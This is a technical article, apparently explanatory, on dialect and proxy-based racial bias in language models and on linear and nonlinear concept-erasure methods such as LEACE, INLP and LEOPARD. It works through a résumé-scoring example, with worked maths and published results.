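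*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes how Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady", which gave more than half a million scored observations. They found that the models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss this bias, because it is in the probabilities of words rather than in the final text. The recruiter's scores also come from inside the model, so a model that writes politely about every applicant could still give her biased scores.

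Bias also depends on how the question is put to the model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, both one at a time and in pairs, and found more bias in the paired comparisons. The recruiter scores each résumé separately, which is probably safer in this respect than asking a chatbot to choose between two applicants.

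### Proxies and redundant encoding

Dialect is one of many proxies for race. A résumé may also mention a neighbourhood, college, church or student society. Each may be a weak clue, but together they can reveal race very reliably, and removing one leaves the others. This redundant encoding is why deleting explicit mentions of race does not work.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how much can still be inferred after such a deletion in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 Reddit profiles, labelled eight personal attributes by hand, and asked nine language models to infer them from the comments. The attributes did not include race, but they did include location, place of birth and income, which can all serve as proxies for it. GPT-4, the best of the nine, got 85.5% of the labels right on its first guess, with 97.8% for sex and 92.7% for place of birth. In one example, it placed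 a writer in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which replaced every place, person, organisation, date and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, still far higher than one would expect with every detected place name removed. The tool worked best on explicit clues. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where human labellers had found an attribute easiest to infer and by only 8 where they had found it hardest, although the hardest class had at most 23 labels. These results are from 2023 models, and current models are likely to be better at inferring attributes from anonymised text.

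Inside the model, some of the same information lies along simple directions. Chen and colleagues' probes used activations of 5,120 numbers from Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, and identified the user's gender with 94% accuracy, education with 96%, socioeconomic status with 97% and age with 98%. Accuracy would probably be lower on real conversations, because the models that wrote the test conversations were told to make the attribute show. The directions also affected the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some.

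*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested race, which Chen and colleagues did not. Using probes and questions, it found that models infer a user's race and gender from stereotypical topics of conversation when the user has stated neither. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user explicitly gave a different identity. Proxies can therefore still influence the model's inference when the label is deleted or a correct one is added.

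### Why swapped names can miss the proxies

The recruiter might estimate her race direction from counterfactual pairs of résumés with swapped names, by averaging the differences between their activations. Everything else is identical within each pair, so the neighbourhood and the college cancel out of the subtraction. Call the result n, the direction for names. If she projects n out of the competence vector, swapping a name no longer changes the score, at least on average. Her two groups of applicants can still have different scores, because

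score gap = sum over proxies of (difference in how common the proxy is) × (its effect on the score)

Suppose that living in a certain neighbourhood lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, and having gone to a certain college lowers it by 1 point. If 40% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants live in that neighbourhood, and 30% and 10% respectively went to that college, then Black applicants score 0.35 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9 points lower on average, even if the two groups are equally competent.

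This would not happen if the model combined all the clues into a single race direction, because removing that direction would remove the effects of a name, a neighbourhood and a dialect together. The dialect experiments make a single direction doubtful. If an explicit mention of race and a dialect moved activations the same way along one line, they would shift any linear score the same way. But GPT-4 associated the mention with "brilliant" and the dialect with "ignorant".

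Schröder, Schulz and Hammer ran a more direct test in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*. They trained linear classifiers to detect mentions of racial groups, then applied them to tweets labelled as African American or White English. The classifiers had an F1 score of 0.08, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of texts that should be flagged and were. A badly placed cut-off could explain part of the failure, but the correlations with the dialect labels, which do not depend on a cut-off, were also low.

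Classifiers trained on the dialect itself do much better. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared linear classifiers with small neural networks on eight datasets and eleven families of models. On the same dialect data, the linear classifiers scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 for four families and 0.77 for a fifth. They were no better than guessing on OpenAI's embedding models, and for the other families training failed to converge. The two studies use different measures and partly different models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that many models encode dialect along a readable direction, quite different from the one for mentions of race.

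Linear methods also seem to recover gender better than race. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer found stronger correlations for gender and religion than for race and disability. Their classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.91 when trained and tested on biographies labelled by gender, but only 0.45 when trained on other datasets. The biographies' labels come from pronouns, so a classifier can do well there by detecting "she" and "he". Race has no such simple marker, and its labels may indicate a mention of a group in one dataset and a dialect in another. We therefore can't easily tell how much of the gap between gender and race comes from the models and how much from the data. Either way, success at removing a gender direction is weak evidence that the same method will work for race.

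The recruiter could instead compare the average activations of her Black and White applicants' real résumés. In the example, this difference is n plus 0.35 times the neighbourhood's direction plus 0.2 times the college's, so each proxy enters in proportion to how much more common it is in one group. She would need to know the applicants' race to compute it. The difference can also contain competence, by the same algebra as before with the roles of race and competence exchanged:

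difference between groups = r + [P(y=1 | z=1) − P(y=1 | z=0)]·u

The vector r stands for everything correlated with race, including proxies. If 50% of one group's résumés and 40% of the other's express competence, the estimated race direction contains 0.1·u, and projecting that direction out can remove some of the competence she wants to measure.

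## Which projection ensures that no linear score tracks the attribute?

The recruiter can take a race direction from a probe's weights or from the difference between the two groups' average activations. Projecting out either one makes the competence vector orthogonal to it, but only projecting out the difference between the averages guarantees that the two groups get the same average score.

### Orthogonal to a race direction, but unequal on average

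The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average activation. For any concept vector c, therefore,

score gap between the groups = c · d

where d is the mean difference. The gap is zero if c is orthogonal to d, and not otherwise.

Take activations with two numbers and let d = (1, 0.5). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The groups differ less on the second number, but it is also much less noisy, so a good probe gives it more weight. If the numbers follow bell curves, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances:

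a = (1 / 1, 0.5 / 0.25) = (1, 2)

The table shows what happens when the recruiter projects a or d out of two different concept vectors.

| Concept vector | Gap before | Direction projected out | New vector | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | a, the probe's weights | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.6 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0 | a, the probe's weights | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | d, the mean difference | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 |

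In the first row, the new vector is orthogonal to the best possible probe for race, yet 60% of the gap remains. The second row is worse, because the original vector gave the groups equal average scores and the projection created a gap. Both rows end at the same vector because, in two dimensions, only one line is orthogonal to a. An auditor who checked only whether the new vector was orthogonal to the probe would approve both edits.

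In general, projecting out a changes the gap to

c · d − (c · a)(a · d) / (a · a)

which is zero for every c only if a and d lie along the same line. Here the cosine between them is 0.8. Yao and colleagues' warning that mean differences and probe weights are different kinds of object therefore has a practical consequence: one of them is the right thing to project out and the other generally is not.

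A new probe can still predict race after the direction a is removed from the activations, because the groups' averages still differ by (0.6, −0.3). With two equally large groups, the best probe is right 76% of the time before the projection, and a retrained one is right 64% of the time after it.

### Equal averages are necessary and sufficient

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following properties of a set of activations are equivalent, so that if one holds, they all do:

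- **Linear guardedness.** No linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess.
- **Equal means.** Every group has the same average activation.
- **Zero covariance.** No entry of the activation covaries with group membership.
- **Statistical parity of scores.** Every linear score has the same average in every group.

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is the loss people normally use to train probes.

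Every linear score has the same average in each group exactly when the groups have equal average activations. If the average activations are equal, the average scores are too, because the score is linear. Conversely, each entry of the activation is a linear score, so if all linear scores have equal averages, the average activations match in every entry. With two groups, the covariance between the activation and group membership is p(1 − p)d, where p is one group's share of the sample and d is the difference between the groups' average activations, so the covariance is zero exactly when d is zero.

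If we replace each applicant's activation with the average for their group, any linear predictor of race gives each applicant the group's average prediction. With a convex loss, this cannot raise the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to averages of any number of predictions. For example, if two applicants in the group labelled 1 get predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If both get the average prediction of 0.5, the error is 0.25. When the two groups have the same average activation, the replacement gives everyone the same prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

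Conversely, linear guardedness requires d to be zero. Giving small weights w to a probe that always predicts the share p changes its logistic loss, to first order, by −p(1 − p)(w · d). If d is not zero, small weights pointing along d therefore make the probe better than the constant guess, which linear guardedness rules out.

The theorem turns the choice of projection into a simple test. An edit that replaces each activation x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, changes the mean difference from d to Pd. The edited activations are linearly guarded if and only if

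Pd = 0

In other words, d must lie in the null space of P, the set of vectors that P maps to zero. With more than two groups, P must map every difference between group means to zero. Five groups give at most four independent differences, so removing four directions is enough, however many dimensions the activations have.

The condition Pd = 0 also makes the recruiter's edited vector orthogonal to d. As before, editing the activations with P is equivalent to replacing c with Pᵀc, and (Pᵀc) · d = c · (Pd) = 0. She has only one score to correct, so she could also choose any other vector orthogonal to d. The condition matters more to someone who wants to release edited activations for others to score, because it covers scores nobody has defined yet, such as creditworthiness or friendliness.

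### How LEACE makes the smallest change

Many matrices satisfy Pd = 0, including the one that maps everything to zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. It has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the average activation, then rescale and rotate so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
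2. **Project.** Find the mean difference in the new coordinates and project it out in the ordinary, orthogonal way.
3. **Unwhiten.** Undo the rescaling and rotation, and add the average back.

Suppose an applicant's activation differs from the average by (2, 0). In the example, whitening divides the two numbers by their standard deviations, 1 and 0.5, so the applicant stays at (2, 0) while the mean difference becomes (1, 1). Projecting that out gives (1, −1), and unwhitening gives (1, −0.5). The edit moved the applicant by 1.12. Projecting d out of the original activation would have given (0.4, −0.8), a move of 1.79. (Belrose and colleagues whiten with the variation in the whole sample, whereas this example uses the variation within groups. With two groups, both lead to the same projection.)

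The general formula is

edited x = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened differences between groups. For two groups it simplifies to

edited x = x − [a · (x − μ) / (a · d)] d

This is an oblique projection. The probe's weights a determine how much to subtract, and the mean difference d determines the direction. On the concept vector the roles swap:

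edited c = c − [(c · d) / (a · d)] a

For c = (1, 0), this subtracts half of a and gives (0.5, −1), which has no gap. The recruiter's first attempt, in the table above, subtracted the right vector but too little of it, a fifth instead of half. LEACE subtracts nothing from c = (0.5, −1), which already has no gap. Of all linear scores with equal group averages, LEACE's version stays closest on average to the original score.

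Linear guardedness requires the edit to map d to zero, but the edited activations need not be orthogonal to d. Some edits can therefore change the activations less than an orthogonal projection does, even though that projection moves each point to the nearest point in the space orthogonal to d. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which an activation's first number and the attribute are each independently +1 or −1 at random, and the activation's second number is their sum. Only the second number is correlated with the attribute. The best orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which changes the activations by 2 on average in squared distance. LEACE replaces it with the first number, which removes only the attribute's contribution and reduces the average change to 1.

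The recruiter needs group labels to compute the LEACE projection but not to apply it, so they can score new applicants without asking their race. Belrose and colleagues also describe an even smaller edit, which requires labels for everyone and shifts each group's activations to the common average. But this would add a different constant to an applicant's score depending on their race.

### Which other methods meet the condition

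Several older methods can also equalise the averages, although their inventors did not prove it. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It removes d orthogonally and so satisfies the condition for two groups. When they tested it on embeddings of male, female and neutral words, a linear classifier trying to separate the three classes afterwards had 34.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

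A few extreme examples can shift a mean a lot, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proposed using each group's Tukey median, a point with many examples on every side of it. They proved that making these medians equal forces a linear classifier to make at least a certain number of mistakes. But groups with equal medians can still have different means, so the median version does not guarantee equal average scores. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

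Spectral removal, from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), uses the covariances between the activation's entries and the group labels to find the directions that covary most strongly with the labels, then removes them. Removing every direction with nonzero covariance meets the condition, and for two groups this is the same as mean projection. The theorem therefore implies that removing one direction should have been enough in the paper's test on gendered words, but doing so left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. The likely explanation is that Shao and colleagues did not subtract the averages first, in which case the strongest direction mostly reflects what the two sets of words have in common.

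In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe to predict the attribute, projected out its weights, and trained another on what remained, repeating the process because they knew one round would not be enough. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

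The theorem explains the large number differently. Removing one direction is always enough to equalise the averages of two groups, and INLP needs many because it removes directions other than d. In the two-number example, the first round removes a and leaves a mean difference of (0.6, −0.3). The second round removes the only remaining dimension, so the activations no longer carry any information. Projecting out d would have left one dimension intact. INLP does meet the condition once d is a combination of the directions it has removed, which happens if the rounds continue until no probe beats a constant guess.

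Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, ran INLP on CLIP's representations of face photographs and then trained new linear probes:

| Directions removed | Accuracy for race (seven groups) | Accuracy for gender (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 95% |
| 1 | 71% | 93% |
| 5 | 27% | 68% |
| 10 | 19% | 59% |
| Guessing | 14% | 50% |

No method could have succeeded for race by removing only one direction, because seven groups generally have six independent mean differences. For gender, removing the mean difference would have equalised the group averages in one step, whereas INLP still left some linear signal after ten steps.

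The number of extra dimensions INLP removes grows with the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and INLP to remove information about part of speech, which had 18 classes, from the activations of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

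In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced RLACE, which searches for the projection directly. One optimisation adjusts a probe's weights to lower its loss, while another adjusts an orthogonal projection to raise it. When the probe is a linear regression, they found the exact solution, which removes the covariance between the activation and the attribute. For two groups, this covariance points along d. They also used this solution to prove that INLP's first direction is generally not the best one.

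RLACE has no formula for logistic regression, so it alternates small steps on each side, over a slightly enlarged set of matrices that makes the search easier, and meets the condition only approximately. The later theorem shows that removing d solves the logistic case too, because it raises every convex loss to that of a constant guess. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, RLACE came close to erasing gender but took about 100 times as long as LEACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents RLACE as a special case of a broader editing method, which makes gradual updates where INLP makes full projections.

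Methods that meet the condition can still differ in where they put the edited activations. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections remove the same directions, a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations makes the same predictions with either projection, provided that training doesn't penalize large weights. The choice of projection matters if training does include such a penalty, or if one keeps the old weights, as the recruiter does with her competence vector.

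Their own method, SPLICE, uses this freedom to protect a chosen task. It removes the attribute's covariance with the activation and leaves the task's covariance unchanged. The recruiter could use it to keep the difference between the average competent and the average incompetent résumé, unless that difference points in the same direction as the difference between the racial groups.

### Natural text or counterfactual pairs

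The theorem applies to whatever texts the recruiter uses to compute d. She could use her applicants' real résumés, or counterfactual pairs in which only the name changes. The pairs include both versions of every résumé, so names are unrelated to neighbourhood, college and competence. The theorem then gives equal average scores in this artificial population.

As before, a mean difference from natural text contains some competence if the groups' rates of competence differ. With u = (2, 0) for competence, r = (0, 3) for membership of the first group, and rates of 50% in that group and 40% in the other, it is

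d = r + 0.1·u = (0.2, 3)

Let the concept vector be (2, 0), which contains no race at all. A competent résumé scores 4 points more than an incompetent one, race makes no difference, and the first group averages 0.4 points more because more of its résumés are competent. The two ways of estimating the direction lead to different results:

| | Natural text: project out (0.2, 3) | Counterfactual pairs: project out (0, 3) |
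|---|---|---|
| New concept vector | (1.99, −0.13) | (2, 0) |
| Gap between group averages | 0 | 0.4 |
| Effect of race on two equally competent applicants | 0.4 points less for the first group | 0 |

A projection estimated from natural text equalizes the groups' average scores in the population by marking down members of the group with more competent résumés. One estimated from counterfactual pairs makes the score invariant to the marker but leaves the gap in averages. The recruiter's choice between them should depend partly on why the competence rates are 50% and 40%. If whoever judged competence favoured the first group, the gap of 0.4 is itself a bias, and swapping names will not remove it.

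The score is also invariant to the marker only on average. Suppose that changing the name moves one résumé's activation by (1, 3) and another's by (−1, 3). The mean of these differences is (0, 3), so projecting it out leaves the concept vector (2, 0) unchanged. Changing the name then raises the first résumé's score by 2 points and lowers the second's by 2. To give both versions of each résumé the same score, the recruiter would have to remove every direction in which the two versions of any résumé differ.

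*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a compromise for natural data. Its method, task-conditional LEACE, separates the covariance with the attribute into a part found among examples with the same task label and a part that exists only because the attribute and the task are correlated, then removes only the first part. For the recruiter, this would mean comparing résumés across races, separately among the competent and the incompetent, and removing the differences found in each group. Neighbourhood and other proxies would still be treated as part of race, but competence would not.

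He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Before any edit, a linear probe ranked a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one 91% of the time. Ordinary LEACE reduced this to 73%, and the task-conditional version to 86%.

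They also proved that, if the attribute and the task are correlated, a linear score that is higher on average for competent applicants cannot have equal averages across races both overall and among equally competent applicants. If the averages are equal at each level of competence, the overall gap between races is the difference in competence rates times the number of points competence adds to the average score, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 in the example.

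### Limits of the guarantee

Two groups can have the same average score but very different distributions. Suppose that on some linear score, three quarters of group A score 1 and one quarter score −3, while three quarters of group B score −1 and one quarter score 3. Both groups average zero, but someone who guesses "A" for scores of 1 or −3 and "B" for the others is always right. Guessing "A" for scores above zero and "B" for scores below it is right 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem covers convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. A yes/no decision with a cut-off can therefore still treat the groups differently, and nonlinear probes may recover the attribute.

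The guarantee also covers only the edited layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer outputs the amount by which the score described above exceeds 1, or 0 if it does not. Its average output is 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the group averages differ again. This does not affect the recruiter if she reads her scores from the edited layer, but it matters if the model goes on to write an answer.

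Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit each projection to activations that the earlier ones have already changed, because projections fitted to the unedited model may fail when applied together. Oblique projections can also lengthen activations, which in some models grew until the computation broke down. Mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection solved this problem. The mixture keeps the guarantee because any weighted average of two matrices that map d to zero also maps d to zero.

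Further training can undo the protection too. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that if a network keeps training after the projection is fitted, the attribute can move into directions that the projection does not remove. Its system refits LEACE every five passes through the training data.

The guarantee also applies only to the population used to compute the projection, taken as a whole. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier can still predict gender among nurses even when gender is guarded across a data set of many professions. They therefore trained each round's classifier on a single profession. Similarly, if fewer Black applicants next year come from the neighbourhood that lowers scores, the mean difference changes, and a vector orthogonal to the old difference may no longer give equal average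 scores.

Even within one population, the recruiter knows d only from a sample. A new linear probe can do no better than chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so its failure there is no evidence about other applicants. He et al. compared probe performance on fitting data and new data, using photographs of celebrities, 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the fitting data, the probes ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other exactly 50% of the time. On new photographs, the average was between 53.8% and 55.4%, depending on the model.

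They estimate that the squared length of the mean difference that remains in the population, measured in whitened coordinates, is roughly

(D − 1) / (n·p(1 − p))

where D is the number of dimensions, n the number of examples and p one group's share. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 résumés, 20% of them from Black applicants, this is about 4.8. The worst linear score would then have a gap of 2.2 standard deviations, although a real probe would do less well because it would have to find that direction from limited data.

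The recruiter's score typically has a much smaller gap, because she chose her competence vector independently of these sampling errors. For one fixed score, the same reasoning gives a typical gap of 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), or about 0.08 standard deviations with 1,000 résumés and 0.25 with 100.

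## What can still be recovered after a linear projection, and can nonlinear erasure prevent it?

LEACE and mean projection give every linear score the same average in both groups, but they leave in place any difference that does not show up in the averages. A small example has two numbers per activation. The first is 1 if the applicant is competent and −1 if not. The second is 1 if the résumé is written formally and −1 if not. All four combinations are equally common, but in group A the two numbers always agree, and in group B they always differ:

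| | Activations | Average | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Group B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The group averages are equal, so by the LEACE theorem these activations are already linearly guarded, and LEACE would not change them. But the product of the two numbers still identifies the applicant's group with certainty.

A single linear score can also reveal a person's group, because groups with the same average score can have different distributions. On the vector (1, 1), everyone in group A scores 2 or −2 and everyone in group B scores 0. Scores on the recruiter's competence vector, (1, 0), do not reveal the group in this example, because half of each group scores 1 and half scores −1.

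A language model can extract the group with two units in its next layer. One outputs the sum of the two numbers if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for the sum with its sign reversed. Their outputs add up to 2 for group A and 0 for group B. Current language models are transformers, whose layers each contain thousands of units of roughly this kind. Their attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, also multiplies activations together. This remaining information matters if the recruiter lets the model keep running and asks it whom to interview, or if she releases the activations to someone who can train any kind of classifier on them.

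### Early evidence from word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether words still grouped by gender in the embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected out a gender direction. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 words most strongly associated with men before debiasing (including "burly" and "rookie") and the 500 most strongly associated with women (including "petite" and "sassy"). A clustering algorithm without gender labels then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

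In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly associated words and tested it on the other 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before.

Their explanation is that subtracting one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier that learned to favour some stereotypically male words could therefore favour other such words too.

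These results do not show that the remaining information was nonlinear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done about as well. The gender direction came from only ten word pairs, so it may not have matched the mean difference between the two sets of 500 words. A better direction might have removed much of what the clustering found.

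In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test, also on male-associated and female-associated words. After they erased gender with a linear method, a linear classifier was right only 54% of the time, close to guessing, but a neural network with a single hidden layer was still right 97% of the time, so gender remained almost fully recoverable.

### What predictions reveal about an erased attribute

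Someone who receives guarded activations might use them only in a linear classifier for an ordinary task, such as sorting résumés by profession. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found that whether the classifier's predictions can still reveal the erased attribute depends on how many classes the classifier has.

Suppose a linear classifier applied to the activations answers only yes or no. An observer guessing the group from the answer can guess A for yes and B for no, do the opposite, or ignore the answer. Each strategy is equivalent to a linear classifier with a cut-off, applied to the activations. If no such classifier can predict the group, the observer cannot infer it from the answers either.

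Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for "discretised" classifiers, which output only two probabilities, for example 0.75 on one side of the cut-off and 0.25 on the other. This assumption is substantial because linear guardedness does not limit the accuracy of a classifier with a cut-off. In the four-résumé example, a cut-off of 1 on the vector (1, 1) accepts half of group A and nobody from group B, so guessing A for everyone accepted and B for everyone else is right 75% of the time.

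They also prove a version in terms of accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy by more than ε, then the rates at which the two groups receive a "yes" differ by at most 2ε. In the example, ε is 25 percentage points and the rates differ by 50 points, the maximum the bound allows.

With more than two classes, the predictions can reveal the attribute completely. A multiclass linear classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Give four classes these weights:

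α·(1, 1), α·(−1, 1), α·(−1, −1), α·(1, −1)

The résumé (1, 1) then gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the first class has a probability of 99.5%. The other three résumés work the same way, so the predicted class identifies the résumé and therefore the group. Each class's score has the same average in both groups, but comparing the scores with one another reveals the group.

The construction works whenever flat boundaries can divide the activation space into regions that each contain members of only one group, provided there are enough classes. This matters for language models because they choose the next token with a softmax over their whole vocabulary. Earlier work, including the paper that introduced INLP, had implied that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased attribute.

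Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short online biographies labelled by profession and gender. They erased gender from BERT's activations with RLACE, then trained multiclass classifiers to make their predicted classes reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. These classes had no meaning of their own, so the result shows what a determined adversary could do. The predictions of ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender.

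### Kernel methods

To defeat every possible classifier, an edit must make the activations statistically independent of the group. This requires the activations to have the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average.

One approach is to add nonlinear features, such as squares and products, and then erase linearly from the longer list. In the four-résumé example, adding the product gives (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). The groups' averages are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so projecting out their difference deletes the product. For very long lists, this is practical with a kernel, a function that computes the dot product of two such lists without writing them out.

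In the example, the list after the projection is (x₁, x₂, 0), but anyone can multiply the first two numbers again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out more generally that these methods protect only against linear classifiers in the longer list, so a classifier that looks for nonlinear patterns there can still succeed.

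*Kernelized Concept Erasure* found the same in practice. Ravfogel and colleagues used several kernels with RLACE, which trains an eraser against a classifier, then trained a network to turn the results back into ordinary embeddings. A new classifier with the same kernel as the eraser predicted gender with an average accuracy of 49% to 75%, depending on the kernel. A small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used, and a classifier using the same family of kernel with different settings could reach 98%.

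The method slightly reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier on BERT's activations for the biographies, from 76.9% to 74.2%. But its nonlinear kernels had little advantage over the linear one. On a test of how strongly male and female names are associated with science and the arts, every kernel lowered the bias score from 1.56 to about 0.74.

### Matching distributions with a linear projection

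An orthogonal projection can also defeat nonlinear classifiers if it removes enough dimensions. In the example, dropping the second number leaves a 1 for half of each group and a −1 for the other half. No classifier can then recover the group, because computing the product requires both numbers.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that searches for such projections. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training adjusts the projection until the groups' distributions look alike. LEOPARD measures how much the distributions differ with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar activations are within each group with how similar they are across groups. With LEOPARD's Gaussian kernels, this discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The stronger version first removes the mean differences with an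 orthogonal form of LEACE.

LEOPARD is convenient for the recruiter because she can apply its orthogonal projection to her concept vector instead of to each activation. If the projected activations have the same distribution in both groups, so does her edited score, and any cut-off accepts the same share of each group.

How much other useful information erasure removes depends on how widely the attribute is spread across the representation. On the biographies, a nonlinear classifier identified gender from BERT's activations 99.4% of the time before the edit. After LEOPARD reduced the activations from 768 dimensions to 150, the classifier's accuracy was 55.9%, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

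The test that comes closest to race used tweets labelled as African American English or standard American English. LEOPARD kept 15 of 300 dimensions, which reduced accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy at predicting sentiment (happy or sad) fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods that use neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, removed more dialect information and preserved more sentiment information, with accuracies of 53.7% on dialect and 73.9% on sentiment.

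Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that their method assumes everything about the attribute lies in a set of directions that can be deleted. If a model encodes dialect nonlinearly, there may be many such directions, and they may also carry a lot of other information.

### How much information can survive perfect erasure?

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive an upper limit that applies to every method. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Let X be the original activation, A the group and Z the edited activation. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once one knows the group, and I(Z; X) is the information that Z carries about X. Z is computed from X alone, so

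I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) is zero, and I(Z; X | A) cannot exceed H(X | A). Therefore

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

In the four-résumé example, an activation carries two bits because there are four equally likely possibilities. Knowing the group leaves two possibilities, so at most one bit can survive erasure. Keeping only the first number reaches this limit.

To construct edits that reach the limit, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible activations and that none occurs in more than one group. If the groups' activations also have matching probabilities, one can pair each activation from group A with an equally likely one from group B and give both the same output. In the example, this pairs (1, 1) with (1, −1), and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1). If the probabilities do not match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the edit must assign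 some outputs at random and keeps less than the limit allows.

The method also requires an estimate or prior knowledge of how likely each activation is. On artificial data with known, matching distributions, it reached the limit. On real data, the researchers had to estimate the distributions. They erased gender from word embeddings and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings of online comments, but did not test race. In both cases, the edited embeddings revealed less about the attribute than those from LEACE, INLP, FaRM and KRaM. Erasing religion only slightly increased the error in predicting the comments' toxicity.

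Even when an activation has hundreds of numbers, the one bit lost can be information that the recruiter needs. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 50% of one and 40% of the other are competent. After perfect erasure, any rule for accepting applicants accepts the same share of each group. A rule that made no mistakes would have to accept 50% of one and 40% of the other, so every rule misjudges at least 5% of applicants on average, regardless of the erasure method.

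### Training a network to erase the attribute

The most recent methods replace the projection with a neural network. Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, trains one to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how much smooth functions of the edited activation vary with functions of the group label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the group are independent. Unlike the older kernel methods, Obliviator computes HSIC on the activations it outputs, so training penalises it if a deleted product can be recomputed from them.

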